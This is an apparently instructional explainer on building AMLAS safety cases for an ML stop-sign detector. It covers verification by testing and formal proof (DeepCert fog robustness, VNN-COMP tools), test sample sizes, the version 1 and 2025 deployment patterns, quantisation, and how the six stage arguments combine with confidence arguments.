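    - G5.3: The model satisfies the requirement on the test data (context C5.1: the verification data [P])
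      - G5.5: The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement
        - Sn5.2: Test results [Z]
      - G5.9: The test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context
        - Sn5.1: Verification data justification [AA]
      - G5.6: The test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational platform
    - G5.4: Formal verification demonstrates {formally specified properties} (context C5.2: the properties; justification J5.2)
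      - G5.7: The results prove that the properties hold in the model
        - Sn5.3: Formal verification results [Z]
      - G5.8: The formal model is sufficiently representative of the model and its operating environment

G5.3 is the testing branch and G5.4 is the formal branch. AMLAS defines the choice between them as "at-least-1", so a team can use either or both, and the AMLAS Tool lets it delete one. The team explains its decision in J5.1. For MLR1 the decision is easy because mean average precision is a score over a whole set of images, and testing is the natural way to get it. For MLR2 the team might use both branches.

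In version 1, S5.1 also has a hollow diamond, which means the team can add other kinds of verification if it supplies the argument and evidence for them. One kind is evaluation by people, and Hawkins and colleagues give the example of showing clinicians the intermediate maps from a retinal diagnosis system, without the diagnosis, to check that they can interpret the maps.

### Independence

Developers who can see the verification data may get those particular images right without improving the model in general. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent for more critical models. Sometimes a separate dataset is enough, but a more critical model may need a different team or organisation to verify it.

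It is hard to keep verification data independent of development after a failure. If the detector misses the sign in 12 foggy images, the developers will want to know why. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that counterexamples from formal verification can guide further training, but for an image model, a counterexample is often a verification image with something added, such as fog. Developers who receive one have seen part of the verification data. If they retrain the model and it passes the same test, the pass is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. The verifiers could avoid this by reporting only the conditions in which the model failed, or by replacing any images they hand over.

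The evidence for G5.2 is in [AA]. Version 1 calls this artefact the verification log, which should record how the team withheld the data from the developers. The 2025 diagrams label it "verification data justification", although the text still refers to a log. A team that follows the new label might write only about the images and leave G5.2 without support.

### The testing branch

G5.5 is the simplest claim in the branch, because the team only has to compare the results with the requirement. G5.9 takes more thought, because Paterson and colleagues want the team to choose verification images with an "adversarial mindset". For the stop-sign detector, they add images at the extremes of each condition and images with combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers. Where no real images of these conditions exist, they would edit other images.

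The team may also need more data after it sees the results. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a car's stopping distance. When tested at evenly spaced values, it gives safe answers at all but three isolated points. The team then has to test around those points to find where the unsafe regions begin and end.

A deliberately difficult set of images helps reveal the detector's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the detector finds the sign on the road. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 97% of frames in ordinary conditions and 80% in difficult ones, and difficult conditions account for 5% of frames on the road. It would then find the sign in about 96% of frames on the road, enough to meet SR1. On a test set in which half the images are difficult, it would find only 88.5% and fail. Since Hawkins and colleagues expect each requirement to use a subset of [P], the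 team could use a random sample of driving to measure the rate and a separate subset of difficult images to look for failures.

G5.6 is necessary because teams often test on a different computer from the one in the car. Before the detector receives an image, the car's software adjusts the light levels, removes noise and resizes the image. If someone resized the verification images with a different program, the detector could perform differently on the road. Hawkins and colleagues say that the team must provide evidence for G5.6, but they don't develop the claim further in version 1. The team could run the same images through the test computer and the car's hardware, then compare the outputs.

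### What a formal proof involves

Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations. A tool searches a stated range of inputs for any that would violate a property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole range.

Formal verification works particularly well when the inputs are a few physical quantities. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses small neural networks with five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state and prove a property for a whole region of situations. Nobody can write down the set of all possible images of stop signs, so a proof about an image model usually starts from one image and covers variations on it.

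The variations have to correspond to real driving conditions. Many proofs show that a model's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a result is little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, deal with this by building the weather into the property. Their method, also called DeepCert, covers haze, blur and changes in contrast. For haze, it replaces each pixel as follows:

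new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. In between, the difference between any two pixels is multiplied by (1 − ε), so ε = 0.5 halves the contrast between the sign and its background.

To check whether a network classifies an image correctly at every haze level up to *p*, DeepCert gives the verification tool Marabou four kinds of constraint: the network's equations, the haze formula, the condition that the haze level ε lies between 0 and *p*, and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If these have no solution, the network classifies the image correctly throughout that range.

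DeepCert can also run ordinary tests, which check one haze level at a time. It uses a binary search, starting at 0.5 and moving to lighter haze after a failure or heavier haze after a success. This is much faster than a proof, but it can miss failures. In one case, testing suggested that a small model could recognise a picture of a truck up to haze level 0.365, but Marabou found that the model mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723. The model was right again by 0.18, and the binary search had not tested any level between those two.

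### Fog and the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to illustrate verification in fog. They plot the detector's mean average precision against the amount of fog, ε, and the detector violates MLR1 once ε exceeds an illustrative value of 0.5. If that is more fog than the car will normally encounter, they say, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements.

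If the team writes a separate robustness requirement for fog, it could instantiate the pattern like this:

| Element | Content for fog |
| --- | --- |
| G5.1 | The detector meets the limit in MLR1 across the stated range of fog |
| G5.2 | A separate team collected the foggy images and ran the tests |
| J5.1 | Tests measure performance in real fog, and proofs cover the densities between those tested |
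| G5.3, G5.5 | The score is at least 0.90 at each fog level in the test |
| G5.9 | The images include enough different signs, distances and densities of fog |
| G5.6 | The test computer gives the same outputs as the car's hardware |
| G5.4, C5.2 | For each sign image in the set, the model recognises the sign at every ε from 0 to 0.5 |
| J5.2 | ε = 0.5 is at least as severe as the fog in the requirement |
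| G5.7 | The tool proved the property for every image |
| G5.8 | The tool analysed the same network that the car will use, and the haze formula is close enough to real fog |

The curve and the proof support different claims, because a score of 0.90 allows the detector to miss some signs, while the property in C5.2 allows no misses. A detector that only just scores 0.90 at ε = 0.5 probably misses some signs, so the property would be false for those images. The haze level that causes an error can vary widely between images of the same sign. In Paterson, Wu and colleagues' results for one small classifier of German speed signs, it ranges from 0.225 to 0.81 across the six images listed. A claim about all six would hold only up to 0.225. A more realistic property for G5.4 would be that a stated share of the images pass.

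**Translating ε into fog.** J5.2 has to connect ε to something that a driver or a weather station could measure. DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole image, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In a common model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign at distance *d* and visibility *V*, this gives:

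ε = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

| Visibility | Sign at 20 m | Sign at 40 m | Sign at 80 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 m | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 200 m | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

At 80 metres, the limit in SR1, ε = 0.5 corresponds to fairly light fog, with visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility were 100 metres, a detector that failed above 0.5 might not find the sign until it was 23 metres away, about the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph on a dry road. Paterson and colleagues aim for the detector to be no worse in fog than a highly competent human driver. A threshold of 0.5 probably falls short of that, since people can make out large dark objects with far less contrast, although a sign is harder to recognise.

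Even with a good value for ε, a proof of this kind covers only the images in the verification set, so it does not cover a sign that is faded or bent in a way that none of those images show. It also covers one condition at a time, so it would not apply to fog combined with rain unless the team put both into the formula. The property concerns images that contain a sign, so the proof does not cover false alarms. To support SR2, the team would need further proofs that start from images without a sign.

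The limit on images is easy to overlook in this pattern because G5.9, the claim that the data is sufficient, belongs to the testing branch and has no equivalent in the formal branch. If a team removes the testing branch and proves robustness around 20 clear photographs of new signs, it can fill every remaining box without explaining why it chose those 20. The team should put that explanation in J5.2 or under G5.8.

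A model can also be robust for the wrong reason. Two of the speed-sign classifiers classified a blank, fully hazed image as the same speed limit. They therefore appeared almost immune to haze on signs of that class, even though no sign was visible at the highest haze level. The team should check how the model classifies an image of haze alone.

DeepCert is for classifiers, which assign one label to an image, not for detectors. Paterson and colleagues would use a different method to prove that small changes to an image do not cause a missed detection.

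### How far the tools have come

Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification could not yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications. The DeepCert proofs show the same limit in 2021. They covered only the smallest models, with 30 images for each. The smallest speed-sign models were 82% and 85% accurate. The best speed-sign classifier reached 99%, but it was a larger network, which the researchers tested but did not formally verify.

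The tools have since improved a great deal. They compete each year at VNN-COMP, where Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the image networks:

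| Benchmark | Network | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| YOLO | Much-reduced object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| cGAN | Networks that generate an image of a car ahead and estimate its distance, with up to 68 million parameters | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| CCTSDB YOLO | Detector with about 100,000 parameters | 39 | 11 | 28 |
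| Traffic signs | Classifiers that use mostly binary weights, with up to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is no longer the only obstacle to verification. The tool proved every property of the largest network in the table but none for the traffic-sign classifiers. In most of the traffic-sign cases, it found a real counterexample, which means the classifier itself violated the property. The kind of property also matters, since some of the VGGNet16 properties involve changing only one pixel.

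Fog may be easier to handle than other changes to an image, because only one number, ε, varies. In the cGAN benchmark only five numbers vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 properties despite the size of the networks. This suggests that proofs about fog could be feasible for a realistic detector. However, none of the competition's published descriptions covers a full-size detector in fog, and the YOLO benchmark uses a much smaller network than the original. The computing time looks manageable, since the rules allowed an average of five minutes for each YOLO property, and at that rate 1,000 images would take about three and a half days on one machine.

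G5.7 also depends on the tool being right. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's results as incorrect, on a benchmark designed to expose such errors. They marked 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, although the count includes missing counterexamples. They marked none from the second-placed tool, which its developers wrote mostly with Claude in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check. Until then, a team could run two unrelated tools and investigate any disagreement.

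G5.8 covers the difference between the network that the tool analyses and the one in the car. Version 1 leaves this claim undeveloped, as it does G5.6. If the team simplifies the detector to make a proof possible, as the YOLO benchmark does, the proof applies to the simplified version. A less obvious difference comes from rounding. Many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this can change the outcome in borderline cases. The team could allow for rounding by proving that the right answer scores higher than the others by at least a small margin.

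### How many cases are enough

The pattern leaves the number of test cases to the team. For a requirement stated as a rate, such as SR1 or SR2, the minimum number is easy to calculate. A detector that succeeds in a proportion *p* of cases has a *p*ⁿ chance of succeeding in *n* independent cases in a row. If its true success rate were 95%, it would pass 58 cases in a row 5.1% of the time, and 59 cases 4.8% of the time. So if the detector succeeds in all 59, the team can claim a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

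For SR2, the team needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 299. Any failures raise the numbers:

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to support 95% success | Cases needed to support under 1% failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 59 cases, sees a failure and then extends the test to 93, a poor detector gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95%. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A detector with a true success rate of 97% meets SR1, but it would get through 59 cases without a failure only about 17% of the time, so most teams should plan for a larger test.

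These numbers do not apply directly to MLR1, because mean average precision is not a count of successes and failures. The team could estimate the uncertainty in that score by recalculating it on many random samples of the test signs.

Successive video frames are not independent cases. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about six seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames per second records about 180 frames in that time. The 59 cases for SR1 could therefore come from two seconds of video of one sign, and the 299 for SR2 from ten seconds of empty road. Successive frames show the same sign in the same light, so a detector that finds the sign in one frame will probably find it in the next, and the other 58 frames add very little information about other signs.

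If each sign appears in *m* frames and the results for any two of those frames have correlation ρ, the frames give roughly as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 180 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

The simplest solution is to take one random frame from each of 59 signs, which supports a claim about frames. Alternatively, the team could treat each approach to a sign as one case and count it as a success if the detector finds the sign in enough frames for the car to stop. This supports a claim about approaches, which is closer to what matters for safety. Either way, the signs should be a random sample from the roads that the car will use. If all 59 signs are in one town, or the team filmed them all on one sunny day, the cases have too much in common.

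To make a claim about each of the four fog levels in MLR2, the team needs at least 59 signs at each level, but it can reuse the same signs by adding synthetic fog. A separate claim for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions would need about 102,000 cases. Proofs can reduce the number of fog levels the team has to test, because each one covers a continuous range, but they do not reduce the number of signs. If a tool proves the fog property for 59 randomly chosen signs, the team can be 95% confident that it holds for at least 95% of signs. To claim with the same confidence that it holds for at least 99%, the team would need 299 signs.

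## The deployment pattern and its 2025 revision

Stage 6 begins when the team installs the verified model in the car, where it receives live images and other components act on its output. York has published two quite different patterns for this stage. Version 1 includes claims about how the car handles the detector's mistakes. The 2025 pattern drops most of these claims but covers differences between the developers' computers and the car's much better.

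### The version 1 pattern

Version 1 divides the argument into integration and operation:

- G6.1: The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements when deployed in the system
  - S6.1: Argue over integration and operation
    - G6.2: The integrated component satisfies them in all the defined operating scenarios (context C6.1: the scenarios [EE]; justification J6.1)
      - S6.2: Argue over the scenarios (context C6.2: integration test results [FF])
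        - G6.4: The test results show that the component satisfies them
        - G6.5: The simulations are sufficiently representative of the real system
    - G6.3: The component satisfies them throughout the system's operation
      - S6.3: Argue over the system's design and its behaviour in operation
        - G6.6: The design of the system ensures this (context C6.3: the erroneous behaviour log [DD]; justification J6.2)
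          - S6.4: Argue over monitoring and response
            - G6.8: The system sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs, erroneous outputs and assumptions
            - G6.9: The system responds to them acceptably
        - G6.7: The component's actual performance in operation satisfies the requirements

An operating scenario is a sequence of events the system may encounter, such as crossing a roundabout or stopping at a red light. The team can test scenarios in a simulator, on the real hardware with simulated inputs, or in a "shadow deployment", in which the new component runs alongside a stable system that stays in use. G6.5 matters because simulators can be misleading. Hawkins and colleagues point out that simulators often leave out sensor noise, such as stray reflections in laser measurements.

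In the erroneous behaviour log, the team records the errors it expects the model to make, based on the model's tests, and the bad inputs the model may receive. The rest of the system has to tolerate those errors. For example, a car can ignore a brief failure to detect a pedestrian it has already seen, because people do not suddenly disappear. It can also use the majority result over several frames.

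To support G6.6, the team has to show that these measures work for the errors its own model makes. For example, a majority vote over five frames raises a detector's accuracy from 80% to about 94% if its errors are independent between frames, but leaves it at 80% if every error persists across all five.

The version 1 diagram has no solution boxes. It shows the integration test results only as context, although they are the main evidence for G6.4.

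### The 2025 pattern

The 2025 pattern starts from the same top claim but supports it differently:

- G6.1: The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements when deployed in the system
  - S6.1: Argue over testing and monitoring of the deployed component
    - G6.2: Any differences from the hardware or software assumed during development do not compromise the requirements (contexts: the deployment assumptions log [DD] and the platform specification [EE])
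      - Sn6.1: Deployment validation report [FF]
    - G6.3: Integration testing demonstrates that the deployment is sufficient (contexts: [DD] and the hardware specification)
      - G6.5: The testing is sufficient to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold after deployment
        - Sn6.2: Integration test plan [GG]
      - G6.6: The component passes the integration tests
        - Sn6.3: Integration test results [HH]
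    - G6.4: The through-life assurance process will ensure that the team acceptably manages any violated assumptions during operation (context: [DD])

The team records in the deployment assumptions log what it assumes about the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model will encounter. It also records how it will detect use outside those assumptions.

The labels [DD] to [HH] appear in both versions of Stage 6, but all five have changed meaning:

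| Letter | Version 1 | 2025 journal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| [EE] | Operating scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
| [FF] | Integration test results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Blank deployment pattern | Integration test plan |
| [HH] | Finished deployment argument | Integration test results |
| [II] | Not used | Blank deployment pattern |
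| [JJ] | Not used | Finished deployment argument |

The goal numbers have changed too. In version 1, a reviewer's comment that G6.4 has no evidence means that the team has no integration test results. In the 2025 pattern, the same comment means that the team has not yet supported its claim about future operation, which is normal before release.

Both documents also contain labelling mistakes. The 2025 diagram labels the hardware specification as [DD], when it should presumably be [EE]. In version 1, the instructions for completing the deployment argument give the inputs and output of the verification stage instead of those of the deployment stage.

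The AMLAS Tool that the Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers has only the older pattern, so a team that wants the 2025 one will have to draw it in other software.

### Gains and losses

The main improvement in the 2025 revision is G6.2, which covers whether the hardware suits the model. Hawkins and colleagues already told teams to check this, but no goal in their Stage 6 pattern covered it. The closest was G5.6 in the verification pattern, the claim that the test platform represents the operational platform, which they left undeveloped.

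The separate test plan also makes it harder to redefine a pass after seeing the results, because the team has to write down the expected results and justify its choice of tests. Both versions require the team to repeat the stage whenever it updates the component. With the 2025 artefacts, the team can compare the new platform with the log to see which assumptions need rechecking.

Most of the losses concern errors. SACE, York's method for the whole system, has places for many of the missing claims:

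| Claim in version 1 | Nearest claim in the 2025 pattern | Where it could go under SACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G6.2: performance in operating scenarios | G6.3, which does not mention scenarios | Stage 8, verification |
| G6.5: realism of simulations | None, though the test plan could cover it | Stage 8, verification |
| G6.6: a design that tolerates errors | None | Stage 6, hazardous failures |
| G6.7: actual performance in operation | None | Outside SACE's scope |
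| G6.8 and G6.9: monitoring and response | G6.4, for violated assumptions only | Stage 6 for errors, Stage 7 for operation outside the intended environment |

Moving the claims about error tolerance makes sense because the people who build the detector may have no control over the brakes, the backup sensors or the rules for combining frames, so they cannot promise that the car will tolerate a missed sign. Paterson and colleagues treat redundancy and recovery as requirements for the whole system.

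But the detector's developers know most about its errors, and they could record them in the erroneous behaviour log for the engineers responsible for the rest of the car. The assumptions log only partly replaces it. If the detector repeatedly misses a faded sign on a clear day, the assumptions about the hardware, software and weather may all still hold, so G6.4 may not apply. Paterson and colleagues write that the system should monitor the component's performance and recover when it falls short, but their pattern has no separate goal for this.

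A team using the 2025 pattern should therefore keep an erroneous behaviour log under another letter and give it to the system safety engineers, who can use it in the SACE analysis of hazardous failures. For that analysis, Hawkins and colleagues suggest prompts such as "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" to help engineers think of possible faults.

### Moving the detector to TensorFlow Lite

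Paterson and colleagues illustrate the 2025 pattern with a change of software. The car's computer is identical to the one in the assumptions log, but it needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter library than the TensorFlow the developers used. Converting the model involves quantising its weights, which means storing them less precisely.

A common method replaces each weight *w* with an 8-bit whole number *q* and a scale *s* that many weights share:

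*w* ≈ *s* × *q*

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635 and *q* can range from −127 to 127. The scale is then 0.635/127, or 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 × 0.005, or 0.125. Each weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit number, and the rounding error is at most half the scale, or 0.0025. But a large network has millions of weights, and their combined errors can change its output. A sign that the original model detects with a confidence of 0.51 might score only 0.49 on the device and be missed if the threshold is 0.50.

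The team could instantiate the pattern like this:

| Element | Content for the stop-sign detector |
| --- | --- |
| G6.1 | The detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 when deployed in the car |
| [DD] | The developers assumed this computer and camera, TensorFlow, and the range of conditions in MLR2 |
| [EE] | The car has the same computer, with TensorFlow Lite and quantised weights |
| G6.2, [FF] | The hardware is identical, and the change of library and weights does not compromise SR1 to SR3 |
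| G6.5, [GG] | The plan repeats the verification tests on the car's computer and justifies why they are enough |
| G6.6, [HH] | The quantised detector passes those tests |
| G6.4 | A named team will monitor the assumptions and act on violations |

The pattern cites the validation report [FF] as evidence for G6.2, but a comparison of specifications can only show that the library has changed. The integration tests, which come later, show whether the change is harmless. The team should therefore update [FF] with those results or cite [HH] under G6.2 as well.

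**How much performance the detector can lose.** Suppose the team tests both versions on one random frame from each of 1,000 signs. The original misses 35 signs and the quantised version misses 45, so the quantised version finds 95.5%, just above the 95% in SR1. But to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the team can accept no more than 38 misses in a test of this size, so only the original passes. The team should also compare the results for each condition, since a small average loss could hide a large one in fog.

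SR3 may be harder to preserve. Some conversions also quantise the values the network calculates, including the position of each box. If the device stores a position as one of 256 values across a 1,920-pixel image, neighbouring values are about 7.5 pixels apart. A stop sign 50 metres away may be 15 pixels wide, so the car could not use the width of the box to locate the sign to within 1.2 metres.

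Paterson and colleagues propose rerunning the verification activities on the deployment hardware. This works for tests, but a formal proof applies only to a particular set of weights, and quantising the network changes them. If the team proved that the original network recognises a sign in fog, it needs a new proof for the quantised network, using a tool that can model quantised arithmetic.

The team also learns little about speed if it feeds in the verification images one at a time. At 30 frames per second, the computer has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If it needs 50, it can process only 20 of the 30 frames each second, and the detector cannot meet SR1 however accurate it is. The test plan should therefore include live video from the car's camera at the full frame rate. It would be sensible to add some operating scenarios too, as in version 1, to check that the car stops.

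Some conversions use sample images to choose the scales. These images should come from the development data, because the verification tests are no longer independent if the team uses verification images.

### Claims about future operation

At release, the team can finish the arguments for G6.2 and G6.3, because their evidence comes from a platform and tests that already exist. G6.4 is a claim about what will happen when an assumption fails in use. The team can show that it has a process for this, but not yet that the process works on the road.

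A trial provides only limited evidence. Suppose the test cars drive 10,000 miles and the team manages every violation. If failures to manage a violation occur independently and at a constant rate, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 3,300 miles. But this result applies only to driving that resembles the trial, and G6.4 is mainly about what happens when conditions change.

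Some problems will also be missing from the log because nobody thought of them. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and White (2025) argue that regulatory approval gives confidence in how a system was developed, but that new hazards can arise from how a hospital uses it or combines it with other systems. According to Paterson and colleagues, one hazard that emerged in this work was a "true positive classification but under-annotated tissue map", meaning that the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The discovery led the team to revisit its original hazard analysis.

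Paterson and colleagues call this kind of review offline monitoring. In online monitoring, the system checks the component's performance against its safety requirements while it is running, and switches to another component or mode if necessary. This is difficult for the stop-sign detector because calculating mean average precision requires someone to label every sign, and the car has no such labels while it is driving.

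The car can identify some of its misses afterwards. If it first detects a sign at 30 metres, it can infer that it probably missed the sign for the previous 50 metres. At 30 mph, that is about 110 frames, whereas SR1 allows about 9 misses in an approach of 180 frames. But if the car never detects the sign, it can't record the misses unless it has a map or another sensor.

How much the team can show before release therefore depends on the assumption:

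| Assumption | How to detect a violation | What the team can show at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car runs the software and weights that the team tested | Check the files each time the car starts | The car refuses to use the wrong files |
| Rain stays within the tested range | Use the rain sensor for the automatic wipers | The sensor gives a warning before the rain reaches the limit |
| Signs look like those in the data | Look for late detections and compare detections with a map | The check finds errors that the team planted |
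| The hazard analysis is complete | Review incidents and changes in how people use the car | Someone is responsible for the reviews and can withdraw the detector |

Hawkins and colleagues use the wiper sensor as an example in SACE. The wipers switch to their fastest setting in lighter rain than the car's limit, so the setting can safely be used instead of measuring the limit directly. SACE also warns that a car near such a limit may switch rapidly between modes, which the team can test for before release.

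At release, the team could truthfully claim that every assumption in [DD] has a monitor, a response and a person responsible, and that the monitors and responses worked in the tests in [HH]. It could put this claim beneath G6.4 as a sub-goal with its own evidence, and add a second sub-goal about results in operation, marked as undeveloped with a hollow diamond. It should also set a date or mileage for the first review and decide in advance which findings would lead it to withdraw the detector.

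The gap was easier to see in version 1 because G6.7 is directly about performance in operation. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that a complete safety case would need further argument and evidence for G6.7. G6.4 is easier to support before release because it concerns a process. But it is a weaker claim, since the team could manage every violated assumption well and the detector could still miss too many signs.

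A team will need to look beyond AMLAS and SACE for detailed help with this work. SACE covers only activities before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues list the development of suitable monitoring as an open question. They cite one example, by Denney and Pai, of an autonomously taxiing aircraft with measures to monitor during operation and defined ways to recover when something goes wrong.

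## How the six arguments join into one safety case

The deployment and requirements arguments directly support G1.1, the overall claim about the component. The verification arguments sit beneath the requirements argument. The data and model learning arguments attach to the side of the structure and do not directly support any claim in it, so a failure in either is easy to overlook.

### From G1.1 to the tests

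Suppose the car gets the positions of stop signs from a map, so SR3 no longer applies to the detector. The team writes two performance requirements for the model. P1 is to find the sign in at least 95% of frames that contain one, and P2 is to report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames that don't. It also writes three robustness requirements, R1 to R3, which apply the same limits in rain, fog and low light. The finished safety case then has this structure, where a black square (■) shows an argument that attaches at the side:

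- G1.1: The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements
  - S1.1: Argue over development and deployment
    - G2.1: The model, as developed, satisfies them
      - G2.3: The ML safety requirements are a valid development of them
      - G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements
        - ■ on context C2.2, the model: G4.1, the development of the model is sufficient
        - ■ on context C2.3, the data: G3.1, the data is sufficient
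        - G2.4: The model satisfies the performance requirements
          - G5.1 for P1
          - G5.1 for P2
        - G2.5: The model satisfies the robustness requirements
          - G5.1 for R1 (rain)
          - G5.1 for R2 (fog)
          - G5.1 for R3 (low light)
    - G6.1: The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements when deployed

The team completes a separate verification argument for each requirement, so there are five copies of G5.1. The other five stages have one argument each, which makes ten arguments in total. In the 2025 patterns, the arguments for those other stages have 25 goals. A verification argument that uses both tests and proofs has nine goals, so the five copies add 45 and the total is 70. If the team only runs tests, each copy has six goals and the total is 55. Either way, more than half of the goals are in the verification arguments.

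SCSC requires every element to have a unique identifier, so the team has to relabel the copies, perhaps as G5.1-P1 and G5.1-R2. For repetitive arguments, it also allows the team to publish one template with a table of the values for each copy. The template must not contain undeveloped goals, so a team using version 1 would first have to support G5.6 and G5.8, the claims about the test platform and the formal model, if its version of the pattern includes them.

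The contexts of G1.1 apply to everything that supports it. If the operating environment, [B], includes thick fog, the environment in all five copies of G5.1 does too, even though none of them repeats it. This rule applies less clearly to the data argument, because that argument supports a context and not a goal. The data pattern also has no context box for [B]. Adding one would be sensible, so that a reviewer can compare the data with the roads the car will use.

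G1.1 needs both branches under S1.1, and the deployment branch relies on the development branch, although no line in the diagram connects them. The deployment argument mainly shows that deployment does not make the detector worse, so it needs the development argument to show that the detector was good enough to begin with. Suppose the detector misses badly faded signs and no test image shows one. The detector may perform just as well after it is moved to the car's computer, and it may pass all the integration tests, which repeat the earlier tests. The deployment argument would then look sound, but G6.1 would be false.

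### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

The black squares are assurance claim points. The idea comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), which proposed dividing a safety case into a safety argument, which covers how the design controls each hazard, and a linked confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument.

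They use a strict rule to separate the safety argument from the confidence argument. Every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and documents may appear only as solutions or contexts. "The detector finds stop signs in fog" belongs in the safety argument, while "the labellers received proper training" belongs in the confidence argument. They argue that without such a rule, engineers include anything that might bear on safety, and the argument grows until reviewers struggle to follow it and can easily miss its weak points.

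An assurance claim point can go on three kinds of assertion:

| Assertion | Example in AMLAS | What the confidence argument must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | G2.2 and G2.3 together establish G2.1 | The sub-goals are enough to support the goal |
| Context | C2.3 refers to the data | It is the right data to use, and it is sound |
| Solution | Test results [Z] support G5.5 | The results are relevant, and the team ran the tests properly |

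For each assertion, the team has to give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts (which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues call "assurance deficits"), and show that those doubts are acceptable. A doubt may be acceptable because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist or would hardly affect the rest of the safety case if it did. In their example, an insulin pump's safety argument relies on a design document that the word processor could have corrupted. They consider this doubt acceptable because nobody has reported such a fault in the software, and tests on the pump itself would reveal an error in the document.

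AMLAS adopts only part of this scheme. Its data pattern has goals that give grounds for trusting the data, but none that address the remaining doubts. AMLAS does tell the team to justify any mismatch between the data and the data requirements in the validation results, [S]. The diagram has no separate claim about this justification, so a reviewer would have to open [S] to find it.

AMLAS also uses very few assurance claim points. The Stage 2 pattern contains ten assertions (four inferences, five contexts and one solution), and only two of them have an assurance claim point. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues accept that a large safety case may not be able to cover every assertion, and suggest prioritising those that matter most for reducing risk. On that basis, the link between G2.3 and its validation results should have a third point, since every test of the model depends on having the right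 requirements.

Some AMLAS goals break the 2011 rule. G5.2, the claim that verification is independent of development, is about how the team worked, and G5.9 is about whether the test data is sufficient. Both are confidence claims, but AMLAS uses them as premises of G5.1. As a result, the verification data, [P], is covered both outside the main argument, by G3.1, and within it, by G5.9.

### Disagreement over the separation

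Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, agree that the main argument and the confidence arguments should be distinct, but object that assurance claim points make it harder to see them together. A reader who doubts one step has to leave the main argument, find the confidence argument for that step and come back. They would instead give each step a "rationale" box with its own short confidence argument beneath it, linked to a fuller confidence case if one exists.

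They tried this on a draft infusion pump safety case with more than 600 elements and found 127 defeaters, or reasons for doubt. The reviewer started with a checklist of five theoretical types of defeater but soon found that searching freely worked better. When they later grouped the defeaters, the groups closely resembled the three kinds of assertion in the table above. This gives some support to the 2011 classification, but the evidence comes from a single, deliberately incomplete case.

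SCSC added assurance claim points to GSN in 2021 and made them more flexible by allowing the confidence argument to be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a separate module. The square that marks a claim point goes on the context box if the argument is about whether a document is trustworthy, and on the link to the box if it is about whether the document is appropriate. In the stop-sign example, wrong labels would make the data untrustworthy, while correctly labelled images of German roads could still be inappropriate. AMLAS covers both concerns in one data argument, so its reviewers have to separate them. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) treats conformance as a third category, alongside risk and confidence.

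*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes a different approach, assessing confidence from several perspectives, starting with whether the argument is logically sound. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues left quantifying confidence to others, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a method that uses the way an argument breaks down its claims. Anyone calculating a probability for G2.2 would need to include the data and learning arguments, because following only the "supported by" arrows would miss both.

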